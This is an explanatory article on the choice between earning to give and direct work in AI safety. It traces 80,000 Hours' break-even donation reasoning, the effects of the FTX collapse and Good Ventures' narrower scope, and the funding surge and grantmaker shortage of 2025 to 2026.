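# Earning to give or direct work for AI safety

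## What earning to give is, and why it had lost favour by 2021

Earning to give means taking a higher-paying job than one otherwise would and donating much of the extra income. The usual alternative is direct work, which means working on the problem itself. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI systems, direct work includes technical research, policy, grantmaking, founding new organisations, and operations (the finance, hiring and administration that keep an organisation running). A software engineer worried about AI can join a safety research group, or stay in a lucrative job and pay for someone else to join it.

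Earning to give comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Its best-known early advocate was William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In *Which field of law should you go into*, MacAskill (2013) told law students that choosing between an "ethical" post such as public defence and a well-paid one in corporate law is not a real dilemma, since a corporate lawyer can do good by donating. In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, MacAskill (2014) gave four reasons for preferring the lucrative career. A high earner can pay for several charity workers, can give to any cause, and can switch causes when the evidence changes. And if the high earner turns down the charity job, someone else will probably do it.

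### The break-even donation

Benjamin Todd, another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, explained the last reason, replaceability, with an example that appears on the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion site. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations makes a difference of fewer than 100 lives, because if that surgeon had not taken the job, another probably would have.

The comparison with donating then takes a simple form. Suppose that a person would produce value V in a year of direct work, and that the next-best candidate would produce R in the same post. Taking the job adds V − R. Suppose that the same person could instead donate D dollars a year, and that one more dollar does an amount of good m wherever the donor sends it. Earning to give then adds D × m. (This ignores any good or harm that the high-paying job does in itself.) The two options are equal at the break-even donation:

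D* = (V − R) / m

D* is the yearly donation above which someone does more good by earning to give than by doing direct work.

Personal fit, or how well a person suits a job, affects V − R, and small differences in ability can matter a lot. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) gives an invented example in which three candidates would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year, and each would use up $100,000 of a manager's time. After that cost they add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing, so the first candidate produces only 36% more than the second but adds five times as much. If the second is next in line, the first adds $40,000 a year by taking the job, which is also the break-even donation if a donated dollar buys a dollar's worth of output. If only the third is available, the employer might as well leave the post empty, and the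 break-even donation rises to $50,000.

Replaceability applies to donations too. If a foundation would have covered a charity's budget anyway, a private gift only frees the foundation's money for its next-best use, whose value is m. A field with a rich and willing funder therefore has a low m and a high break-even donation. Most of the later argument about AI safety concerns the size of m.

Todd's thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012) called the comparison with a single replacement the "Simple Analysis" and faulted it for stopping too early, because the displaced candidate takes another job, which displaces someone there, and so on down a chain. If the rest of the chain produces good worth W, direct work adds V − R + W and the break-even donation goes up. If the displaced candidate ends up unemployed, W is close to zero. By July 2015, 80,000 Hours regarded replaceability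 as a relatively weak argument for earning to give (*‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, 2015). It put more weight on the flexibility of donations and on the fact that some people are unusually good at making money.

### From earning to give to "talent gaps"

The same month, MacAskill tried to correct the public image of 80,000 Hours. In 80,000 Hours' *Only a small proportion of people should earn to give long term* (2015), he reported a straw poll that asked four staff members what share of altruistic graduates from a good university, open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. They answered 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%. MacAskill admitted that the organisation had led with earning to give in its early marketing, and that its staff had once believed a large proportion of people should do it. He regretted not foreseeing how firmly the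 idea would stick.

MacAskill's explanation was partly that new donors had arrived. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, planned to spend most of a multi-billion-dollar fortune over 30 to 40 years. Elon Musk and others had put millions into AI safety, which had been an extremely niche subject a couple of years before. MacAskill added that the shortage of people might be temporary, because AI safety was still so small that it could start new activities and absorb much more money.

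Wildeford (2015), in *A large proportion of people should earn to give long term*, disputed the low numbers and proposed something closer to 50%, if not 80%, because each employee of an effective altruist organisation creates room for a great deal of donated money. Todd replied that this reasoning relied on the example of the Against Malaria Foundation, which needs a couple of staff and can absorb millions of dollars. The charity evaluator GiveWell recommends the foundation because it can use so much money. The same reasoning leads to the opposite answer when applied to a research institute that already has its funding.

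Todd made that reply in November 2015, in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), the essay that set the organisation's message for years. He defined a cause as constrained by a type of talent when one more paid worker of that type would bring much more progress than a donation equal to their salary. AI safety was among his examples. Two academic centres, at Oxford and Cambridge, had won large grants and might not find enough researchers to fill the posts. Musk had given $10 million. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the grantmaker that advised Good Ventures, had added about $1 million, the amount it estimated the remaining good proposals needed. Todd also expected the imbalance to grow, because Open Philanthropy might eventually give away $8 billion and he knew of nothing about to increase the number of people able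 to do the work on a comparable scale.

An economist would naturally respond that an employer who cannot find staff should pay more. In an essay on the reading list of EA Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints*, Vipul Naik suggested that "talent-constrained" organisations might be paying too little. Todd answered that safety researchers took years to train and few people were interested, so higher pay would bring in few more of them. He also argued that a donor who pays computer scientists who are not concerned about the risk cannot easily tell whether they are making progress, since the questions are vague and good research is hard to recognise from day to day. So only people who care about the problem are worth hiring, and money cannot quickly create more of them. Todd later added, in 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* (November 2018), that if an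 employer with ten equally paid staff raises everyone's salary by 10% to attract an eleventh, the eleventh costs about twice the old salary.

These answers are consistent with money buying talent slowly, for instance by paying for training, and Todd accepted that money can always be converted into talent at some rate, and vice versa. He also conceded that giving has a practical advantage, since a person can donate 30% of their income but can rarely devote 30% of their working life to a cause. He still recommended earning to give to people exceptionally suited to very lucrative work, such as founding a technology company or quantitative trading, and to people unsure which cause to support.

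It is less clear whether too many people were earning to give, as Todd suspected. In *Should you switch away from earning to give*, a follow-up to his July post, MacAskill reported that only 10% of attendees at the movement's main conference planned to earn to give long term, below the 15% he had suggested. Organisations surveyed informally at the conference said they were only slightly shorter of people than of money.

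### What employers said a hire was worth

An employer can in principle say how large a donation would make up for losing a worker, which is the break-even donation. MacAskill suggested that job-seekers ask employers for this figure, though he granted that the conversation could be awkward. 80,000 Hours put the question to employers on job-seekers' behalf.

In August 2016, 80,000 Hours first asked effective altruist organisations how much in donations would leave them indifferent about having made their last hire. *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) reports a mean of $505,000 and a median of $307,000 across twelve organisations. 80,000 Hours concluded that a person of similar ability should earn to give if they could donate more than $500,000 over the few years they would have spent in the job. It then noticed that the question had not specified whether the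 money came once or every year. The mean could therefore be anywhere from $126,000 a year, if a single donation is spread over a typical four-year stay, to $505,000 a year.

The next year's question fixed the period at three years. In 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), the median answer was $1 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one. Leaders also estimated that doubling their funding would let them do 28% more good and doubling their pool of applicants 49% more, on average, weighted by organisation size. The medians rose to $3 million and $450,000 in 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), and nine of 27 respondents valued a senior hire at $10 million or more.

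In that last survey, 18 respondents also said how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add one person to the community who could get a technical AI safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit. The median answer was $2.5 million, with a 10th percentile of $350,000 and a 90th percentile of $8.2 million.

Spread over three years, the 2018 survey medians come to $1 million a year for a senior hire and $150,000 a year for a junior one. Hardly anyone can donate $1 million a year, but a successful trader could donate $150,000. So even if the survey answers are taken at face value, earning to give could still make sense for some people.

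80,000 Hours also doubted the estimates, and its 2019 review of the results judged it quite likely that they were wrong. Most respondents gave a gut answer within a couple of minutes, and employers have reasons to think well of their own hires. The question was also about people the employer had already found, tested and trained, who are worth more than a newcomer.

The most serious problem concerns m. An organisation that can raise money whenever it wants has little use for another donation, so it will demand an enormous sum in exchange for a worker. D* can be large because V − R is large or because m is small, and the survey could not distinguish between these causes. If m is small only at that organisation, a donor can give to another that needs money more, and the break-even donation falls. 80,000 Hours therefore thought the figures were most relevant to someone already working at one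 of these organisations, or choosing between a job there and donating to it, and advised other people against relying on them.

### The applicants who could not get in

Organisations were not hiring as fast as one would expect if a hire was worth millions. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, which 80,000 Hours published in October 2018, estimated that these organisations had hired roughly 30 to 50 people over the previous year and acknowledged that they sometimes turned away candidates who looked qualified.

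The best-known account by an applicant is *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, published under a pseudonym in early 2019. It lists 20 applications for jobs and grants in work on the long-term future, movement building and grantmaking, none of which led to an offer. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and only four of the organisations paid for any of it. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students, had eight peer-reviewed publications, and knew several people with similar records and similar results. It stung to be told that the cause badly needed people rather than money, and then to be turned down.

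This was one person's experience, and another applicant replied that they had received offers from several programmes. But figures from 80,000 Hours support the complaint. It put the success rate of a typical application below 10% and counted only 20 to 40 openings a year across about 20 organisations.

Todd had already tried to clear up the confusion in his November 2018 article. He wrote that fields lack people with specific skills, and that "talent" was the wrong word for this. Work on AI was short of machine-learning researchers who understood the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), operations staff who could run a small non-profit, and people with enough policy experience for influential government posts. Roles with more specific requirements are harder to fill, so a severe shortage can mean that most people would not qualify. In his example,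 employers normally accept 1% to 10% of applicants, so one that is three times as keen to hire still rejects at least 70%. For people whose skills did not match, 80,000 Hours continued to recommend earning to give as a high-impact option.

The clarification fixes the argument but makes it apply to fewer people. The break-even donation may be millions of dollars for someone who can get the job, but V − R is zero for someone who can't, so any useful donation would do more good.

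### Todd's estimates of 2021

By the summer of 2021 there was far more money. In July Todd published the fullest account of the balance, 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?*, which estimated that donors had committed $46.1 billion to effective altruism. That total had grown by about 37% a year since 2015. Good Ventures accounted for $22.5 billion, and the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had not existed in 2015, accounted for $16.5 billion. The remaining $7.1 billion came from GiveWell's other donors, other holders of cryptocurrency and people who had pledged part of their wealth or income.

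Spending was far smaller, at about $420 million a year according to an estimate from early 2020, or roughly 1% of the total. Todd estimated from a community survey that the movement had about 7,400 active members. All these figures cover the whole movement, including its large global health programmes. Todd thought the surplus was mainly in work to build the movement and in "longtermist" causes, which concern the far future and which the movement took to include AI safety.

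He called the surplus a "funding overhang" and illustrated it with numbers he described as semi-made-up. In his example, donors want to employ 30% of the members at $100,000 each and can spend 2% of their capital every year without depleting it.

| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed capital | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Yearly income at 2% | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| Members | 2,500 | 7,500 |
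| Salaries for 30% of them | $75 million | $225 million |
| Overhang per year | $125 million | $775 million |

In the model, money grows fivefold, the number of people threefold, and the overhang about sixfold. The 2% withdrawal rate is cautious. Todd noted that donors who meant to spend everything within 30 years could withdraw 3% to 4%, and 4% would raise the 2021 overhang to $1,775 million. The wage bill is a weaker assumption, because the movement was already spending $420 million, nearly twice the model's $225 million. Its donors also paid for things other than members' salaries, such as malaria nets and academic research. Still, $420 million was less than half of the income the model allowed.

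He thought the overhang made people extremely valuable if they could think of large new projects, run them, or judge them as grantmakers. He would prefer one more well-suited person in such a role to one more donor unless the donor gave over $3 million a year, and often over $10 million. For a junior or supporting worker, such as a research assistant or an operations specialist, the equivalent donation was $400,000 to $4 million a year. He valued even a 10% chance of succeeding in a leading role at $300,000 to $2 million a year, and almost nobody who earns to give donates on that scale.

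Those rates were Todd's own judgement, and he described all the figures in the article as "extremely rough" and mostly estimated off the top of his head. When 80,000 Hours posted the article on the EA Forum, he said he had not checked them with the donors. The rates also apply only if the person gets the job. Todd guessed that about 240 supporting roles opened each year in the areas he recommended, and that perhaps 1,000 members were early in their careers and looking for such a role.

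Todd concluded that the value of earning to give had fallen at the margin. He thought people early in their careers should very seriously consider other options first, and those already earning to give should consider switching. He made exceptions for people with unusually high earnings or personal constraints, and for people who could find no other suitable role. Donors could also save their money until the overhang shrank, or support causes with a greater need for funding, such as global health. The exception that would matter most for AI safety was for medium-sized donors, who could take opportunities impractical for the largest ones. Open Philanthropy did not cover every problem and often could not make small individual grants, so Todd thought the movement also needed "angel" donors, just as start-ups need individual backers before venture capital funds will consider them.

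Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, met MacAskill in 2012, heard the case for earning to give and acted on it. Todd called the result arguably a huge vindication of the idea. But the fortune consisted mostly of shares that the founders could not sell in bulk without driving down the price, and Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a market crash or to a competitor. A loss of that size would have reduced the total by about $13 billion and, in his model, cut the yearly overhang from $775 million to about $510 million.

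Within three months, Todd wrote that speaking of a "funding overhang" had probably been a mistake. He said so in his introduction to the text of an October 2021 talk, 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*. In the talk, he told the audience that "talent constraints" had made it sound easy to get a job, and "funding overhang" made it sound easy to get a grant. Neither was easy. Funders had plenty of money for any project they judged good enough, but they had set that bar very high.

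## The FTX collapse and reliance on one funder, 2022 to 2025

In July 2022, months before FTX failed, Todd (2022) wrote in *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'* that the overhang, or surplus of money, already "seems to have gone away". He proposed talking instead about the funding bar, the standard a project has to meet to get funded. The bar rises when the number of good projects grows faster than the money available. A higher bar also means a higher m, the good that one more dollar does, because funders are turning away better projects.

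*Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, an analysis from November 2022, puts the peak of the whole movement's paper wealth at close to $50 billion in mid-2022, when Forbes valued Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022.

### What AI safety lost

FTX's founders launched a grantmaking body, the Future Fund, in February 2022. According to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, a summary of New York Times reporting from December 2022, FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, but $500 million of this was an investment in the AI developer Anthropic. The Future Fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety, and a later count of its published grants comes to about the same, $32 million between February and August. That was a lot for the field, since Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, gave about $46 million in all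 of 2023.

Many recipients had to return grants that FTX had paid after 11 August 2022, in the three months before its bankruptcy. Tan (2024), in *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, leaves FTX out of the funding totals because repayment made its grants more like loans. These totals cover work to build and advise the effective altruism movement, not AI safety research. They fell from $193 million in 2022 to $117 million in 2023, largely because Open Philanthropy spent less.

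FTX's former grantees turned to Open Philanthropy. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (November 2022), Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky announced a pause on most new longtermist commitments, including AI safety. He expected the bar for funding to rise because there were more applicants, Open Philanthropy's capital had shrunk with the stock market (Meta shares in particular), and the field had been growing anyway.

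To find the new bar, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some of FTX's, and worked out how far down the list a sustainable budget would reach. *We're no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (Karnofsky, 2023) reported the result in January. By dollar value, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own grants would have passed outright, and another 30% would have passed under certain conditions, such as taking little time to investigate. Karnofsky's point estimate for the total share that would have passed was 55%. He did not think the rest had been bad grants, and he expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise.

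Todd guessed in early 2023 that an extra dollar was worth about twice as much as it had been the previous summer. If so, the break-even donation had halved.

### Why organisations ran short of money

Even without FTX, Todd's 2021 model has more than enough money to cover salaries. The total falls from $46.1 billion to $29.6 billion, and 2% of that is about $590 million a year, compared with a salary bill of $225 million. Yet in 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, many to individuals, reported a funding gap of roughly $450,000 a month.

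One reason is that the other fortunes had shrunk too. Todd estimated in early 2023 that the movement's capital had fallen by about two-thirds. A third of the $50 billion peak is about $17 billion, which yields about $330 million a year at 2%. The number of people had also grown, and at the 15% a year Todd had assumed, the model's salary bill would have reached about $300 million by 2023. On those numbers, the overhang had almost vanished.

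Donors can also commit wealth long before they spend it. 80,000 Hours noted in 2021 that FTX's founders were giving away only millions of dollars a year, so most of their $16.5 billion never funded anything. Karnofsky assumed in his guidance that longtermist work would receive 30% to 50% of Open Philanthropy's money and that the capital should last 20 to 50 years. Longtermist spending could roughly double from its 2023 rate before it would exhaust the capital in 20 years. A good project could therefore go unfunded while its most likely funder held billions in reserve, and the funder might be right to wait if it expected better projects later.

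New organisations suffered most from the change. 80,000 Hours published a summary of its revised advice in May 2023. It had moved founding a new project from its priority paths to a list of high-impact but especially competitive careers. It cited the loss of funding and the number of projects others had recently started, which made an additional project less valuable.

The changes 80,000 Hours made to its advice on earning to give had more to do with character than with money. It regretted having featured Bankman-Fried as a positive example and now used him as a negative one. It also wrote more about the risks of harm and corruption, and became more sceptical of "highly ambitious" earning to give without ruling it out. This is a reasonable response to a fraud, but it has little bearing on a software engineer who gives away a fifth of a salary. The scarcity of money made that engineer's donations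 more useful. Lewars (2022) drew that conclusion in *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding*, published four days after the bankruptcy filing, and called for more donors "at every level" and for the movement to encourage earning to give.

### Good Ventures narrows its scope

The collapse left Open Philanthropy far ahead of the other funders. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that in 2024 Open Philanthropy made $63.6 million in AI safety grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) $13.2 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $4 million. Several recommenders allocate SFF's money, which comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Open Philanthropy accounted for 79% of the three funders' total, though the comparison omits other donors, governments and AI companies.

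In June 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several areas and, by default, to enter no new ones for the time being. Open Philanthropy announced the decision in *An update from Good Ventures*. The areas made up less than 5% of yearly grantmaking, and Good Ventures still planned to give more overall. But Open Philanthropy warned that such heavy reliance on one funder was a "structural risk".

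Moskovitz explained the decision in the comments. He said that every area he funded also took some of his energy and attention, including the effort of defending it, and he did not want to spend that effort where he lacked conviction. His example was insect welfare, which he would rather leave to a donor who felt strongly about it. When FTX appeared, he had believed that more large donors were coming, but he no longer did.

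These reasons affect how replaceable donations are. If Good Ventures has declined to fund a charity for lack of attention or conviction, a private gift can fund work that would not otherwise happen, and that work may be very good.

People disagreed about who had caused the concentration. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, which runs the online forum LessWrong, complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged his work on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to help more donors give. Another commenter replied that Tallinn already wanted to give, and that more money from Open Philanthropy would not have created an independent donor. Moskovitz accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time lost.

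Other donors replaced some of the money. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, the research group Rethink Priorities said the Navigation Fund had committed to support its insect work through 2026. It had raised some funds for research on digital sentience, or whether AI systems could have experiences, but had no long-term commitments for that work.

### The gaps Todd saw in 2024

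Todd was one of the recommenders in SFF's 2024 round, and what he saw there changed his view of the opportunities for donors. Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (December 2024), estimated that more than half of philanthropic AI safety money came from Good Ventures, which had recently stopped funding several kinds of work:

- a number of think tanks close to the Republican Party, among them the Foundation for American Innovation
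- "post-alignment" causes, including research on digital sentience and rules to govern explosive economic growth
- the rationality community, a network concerned with clear reasoning and AI risk that includes LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
- outreach to high-school students

He listed other work that Good Ventures was not funding, or not funding fully:

- think tanks outside the United States that did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation, probably more than 20 of them
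- technical safety non-profits, such as FAR AI, which Open Philanthropy did support but probably too little, partly because it had struggled to hire grantmakers
- political campaigns, to which foundations cannot contribute
- organisations below Open Philanthropy's bar, including most of those doing "agent foundations", or mathematical theory about how goal-directed systems reason
- nuclear security, which Open Philanthropy considered less cost-effective on average than direct work on AI

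Todd guessed that organisations in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic capital. He thought they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other applicants did in the SFF round. If a dollar does 1.5 to 3 times as much good at these organisations, the break-even donation falls to between two-thirds and one-third of its previous level.

This was one recommender's judgement of one round, and some entries on the list are weaker than others. Open Philanthropy may have been right that projects below its bar were not worth funding, and Todd acknowledged this by writing only that "some" might be worth funding. Its AI governance staff also disputed that right-of-centre policy work was short of money. They said they had searched for such projects for years and that other donors had millions of dollars available, so the shortage was of good projects.

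SFF's own behaviour is better evidence. It had expected to distribute $5 million to $15 million, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) gives a final total of $19.86 million, of which recommenders had allocated $19.01 million. About a third of the total went to causes other than AI safety. Unusually, SFF then advertised what it had left unfunded, in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024). Todd cautioned that the recommenders had put less effort into this list. He also saw gaps himself. For example, SFF gave $250,000 to SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and he would have been happy to see it get $1 million.

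He also explained why smaller donors can fund work that Open Philanthropy can't. Open Philanthropy has few staff for the amount of money it handles, so it easily misses new organisations that need less than $250,000, grants to individuals, and grants that need a quick decision. Checking a $30,000 project can take almost as long as checking a $1 million one, so it makes sense for a large funder to look at the bigger project first. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant has been about $257,000, ten times the Long-Term Future Fund's median.

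A donor who already knows a researcher's work can skip much of the checking. If the project goes well, a large funder such as Open Philanthropy can judge its record and pay for it to grow. Todd called these early backers "angel donors", as he had in 2021. They do the most good when the project would never have started without them. If Open Philanthropy would have found the project six months later, their money only lets it start six months sooner.

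Todd expected new donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, which was a reason to give soon. SFF gave more the next year, a total of $34.33 million, with about $29 million of it for AI (*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 2025).

### Two to five times as much good

In October 2025, Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* estimated that the organization could typically point outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding.

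Some excellent projects, including certain conservative policy groups, fell outside Good Ventures' scope. Todd had described the same gap, but it was already narrowing. According to an update made the day before to the June 2024 announcement, Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds and, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy. A donor who chooses a career to fill one particular gap may find it closed by the time they have money to give.

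Open Philanthropy also argued that the source of funding matters in policy work. A right-of-centre group benefits from having identifiably right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from having European donors. Many grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source, so a gift from another donor can let them accept more from Good Ventures.

The size of this effect depends on the limit. If an organisation will take at most a share s of its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from other donors lets it accept another s / (1 − s) dollars from Good Ventures. At a limit of one half, that is one dollar, which is roughly the figure Open Philanthropy gave. At a limit of one third, it is 50 cents.

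The unlocked dollar is not free, however, because Good Ventures would have spent it elsewhere. Suppose that a dollar does an amount of good v at this organisation and m at the margin of Good Ventures' other grants. With a one-for-one match, the outside donor's dollar adds

v + (v − m) = 2v − m

The donor's dollar does three times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar if v is twice m, but the match adds nothing if v equals m. There is no match if the organisation has not reached its limit or if Good Ventures refuses to fund it. A donor therefore cannot double Todd's figure of 1.5 to 3 times to account for matching, because that figure is for groups outside Good Ventures' scope.

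Open Philanthropy's remaining reasons were its own blind spots and the general shortage of money. It admitted it had been slow to expand technical safety funding and was glad that an independent fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been giving in that area. It also estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate work as to AI safety and security. That comparison may show that the whole field needs more money, but a general shortage raises the value of every dollar, so it cannot explain why an outside dollar would be worth more than one from Good Ventures.

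Open Philanthropy gave no calculation for the range of two to five, and it had an interest in attracting donors. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025) had listed working with other funders as a top priority. Those funders accounted for about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, across all causes. But few people know as much as its staff about which good projects Good Ventures has declined, and Open Philanthropy has little reason to understate the value of its main client's grants. The estimate seems plausible for the donors it describes, who come to Open Philanthropy for advice and follow it.

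### What an ordinary earner can do

Open Philanthropy offered this advice to people giving at least $250,000 a year. Someone who donates 30% of their income would need to earn more than $830,000 to give that much, and someone who donates 10% would need $2.5 million.

Some of the advantages don't depend on the size of the gift. A dollar to a group that Good Ventures won't fund does as much good in a gift of $10,000 as in one of $250,000, provided the group still needs it. If Good Ventures' share of a group's budget is limited, even a small gift from someone else proportionally raises the amount Good Ventures can give. Small gifts from European citizens can also help a European think tank show local support. A typical grant from the Long-Term Future Fund is $25,000.

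The harder part is finding the right project. A full-time engineer has little time to investigate grants, and 40 hours of research is a lot of work to place $10,000 well. Todd suggested that people who wanted a quick answer use Open Philanthropy staff's public recommendations or a fund run by Longview, a philanthropic adviser. Either option saves time, but a donor who copies Open Philanthropy's staff will not correct the staff's blind spots. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) also warns of possible delays at one fund that makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects.

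If a direct-work job would do as much good as $300,000 a year of Good Ventures' marginal money, an engineer whose donations do 1.5 times as much good per dollar would have to give $200,000 a year to match it. At five times, $60,000 would be enough, a fifth of a $300,000 salary. But five times is the top of the range that Open Philanthropy claims for donors advised by its staff, and an engineer choosing alone should probably assume less.

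## New money and too few people to spend it, since late 2025

Within a year of Open Philanthropy's October 2025 appeal for more donors, AI safety had far more money. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the renamed organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and was on track for over $1 billion that year. The 2024 figure is well above the outside estimate of $63.6 million, presumably because it includes fieldbuilding and grants missing from public lists.

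Other funders grew too. These are rough figures for AI safety giving, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Smaller funders | 29 | 50 |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 |

Many of these numbers are guesses. Longview's 2026 figure is double what it moved in the first half of the year. The estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, is based on the grants it had announced by the summer. The figures also count some money twice, because funders sometimes give through one another. Still, funding roughly tripled in a year, and no plausible correction would hide an increase that large.

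### The Anthropic money

A much larger sum may follow. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that valuation (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Associated Press). By comparison, 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that all philanthropic funding for AI safety up to mid-2026 came to less than $5 billion.

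Anthropic's 5,300 employees may give as well. When they donate shares, the company adds up to three of its own for each one, so a fully matched gift of $1 million provides $4 million to charity. The match covers only gifts to 501(c)(3) organisations, the ordinary kind of US charity.

Anthropic itself has also committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. But AI safety is not the fund's stated purpose. Anthropic keeps its safety research inside the company, and the example it gives of what the fund might do is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

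The founders' pledge is not binding, as Canelakes (2026) explained in Fortune in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026) reported that the founders had not specified when or where the money would go. But each founder sold about $280 million of shares at the listing, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Together that is nearly $2 billion before tax, more than the whole field expects to receive in 2026.

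The value of the pledge changes with the share price. The shares first traded at $111.50 and closed at $81.91 on 24 November, when the pledge was worth about $110 billion. Lee (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*, gives a closing price of $111.78 for 2 December, when the pledge was worth about $151 billion. The increase over those eight days is about eight times everything philanthropists had ever given to AI safety.

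Most of the employees' money will not arrive before 2027. Pollard reports that many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring. However, Lee expects a first release of up to 303 million shares, across all restricted holders, on 15 December.

AI safety will also have to compete for the new money. Charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are preparing for the same donors, and at least one co-founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a US government savings programme for children. Donors who own Anthropic shares have a conflict of interest when they consider funding groups that criticise the company.

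In a widely shared estimate, Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, calculated that the leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. If 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive another $1.85 billion a year, slightly more than its expected 2026 funding. If 1% did, the field would receive another $370 million a year, roughly the amount Coefficient committed in August.

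### Who will find the projects

Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its work, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Luke Muehlhauser, one of its managing directors, wrote in a recruitment post in spring 2026 that a new AI grantmaker would probably move over $30 million in their first year, and plausibly over $100 million. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying this matters because, with one fewer grantmaker, the money usually sits in an account for another year.

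Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker, made a quick estimate in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. Dividing the year's expected $1.78 billion among them gives $30 million to $60 million per person.

They assess incoming proposals, but they also look for gaps in the field, design a project to fill one, and persuade someone to lead it. Developing projects this way takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing proposals, and Coefficient closed an open call for AI governance proposals partly to make time for it.

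The $30 million overstates what a new grantmaker adds, since the money would otherwise still be donated, but later. If a year's delay destroys a tenth of its value, the grantmaker adds the equivalent of $3 million in prompt donations. That is still more than almost anyone who earns to give can donate, and about the minimum in Todd's 2021 exchange rate for a leading role. If delay destroys only 2%, the figure is $600,000. It falls further if another funder would have paid for the same projects, and rises if the grantmaker creates an organisation that would not otherwise exist.

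Muehlhauser also wrote that when a strong candidate declines an offer, Coefficient often ends up with one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly weaker one. In the break-even formula, R (the value of the next-best candidate) is then close to zero.

Coefficient has found ways to do more with its limited staff. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient committed $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to start an institute. A few people can evidently grant a lot of money when the recipient is well known. The staff shortage probably matters more for unknown people and small projects.

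### Why good organisations still lacked money

A commenter who sometimes allocates money for SFF doubted the account in Muehlhauser's post. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, including METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and MATS, which trains safety researchers. SFF's temporary recommenders look into such groups for a month or two and then give them millions. He asked why Coefficient can't do the same if this works, and whether SFF should stop if it doesn't.

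Muehlhauser replied that an organisation could do well and still have a funding gap for several reasons:

- It wants money from other funders, which is scarcer than money from Coefficient.
- It could use more money productively, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's bar.
- It found new uses for money after its last grant, and Coefficient has not had time to look again.
- It is waiting for Coefficient to assess a renewal or expansion.

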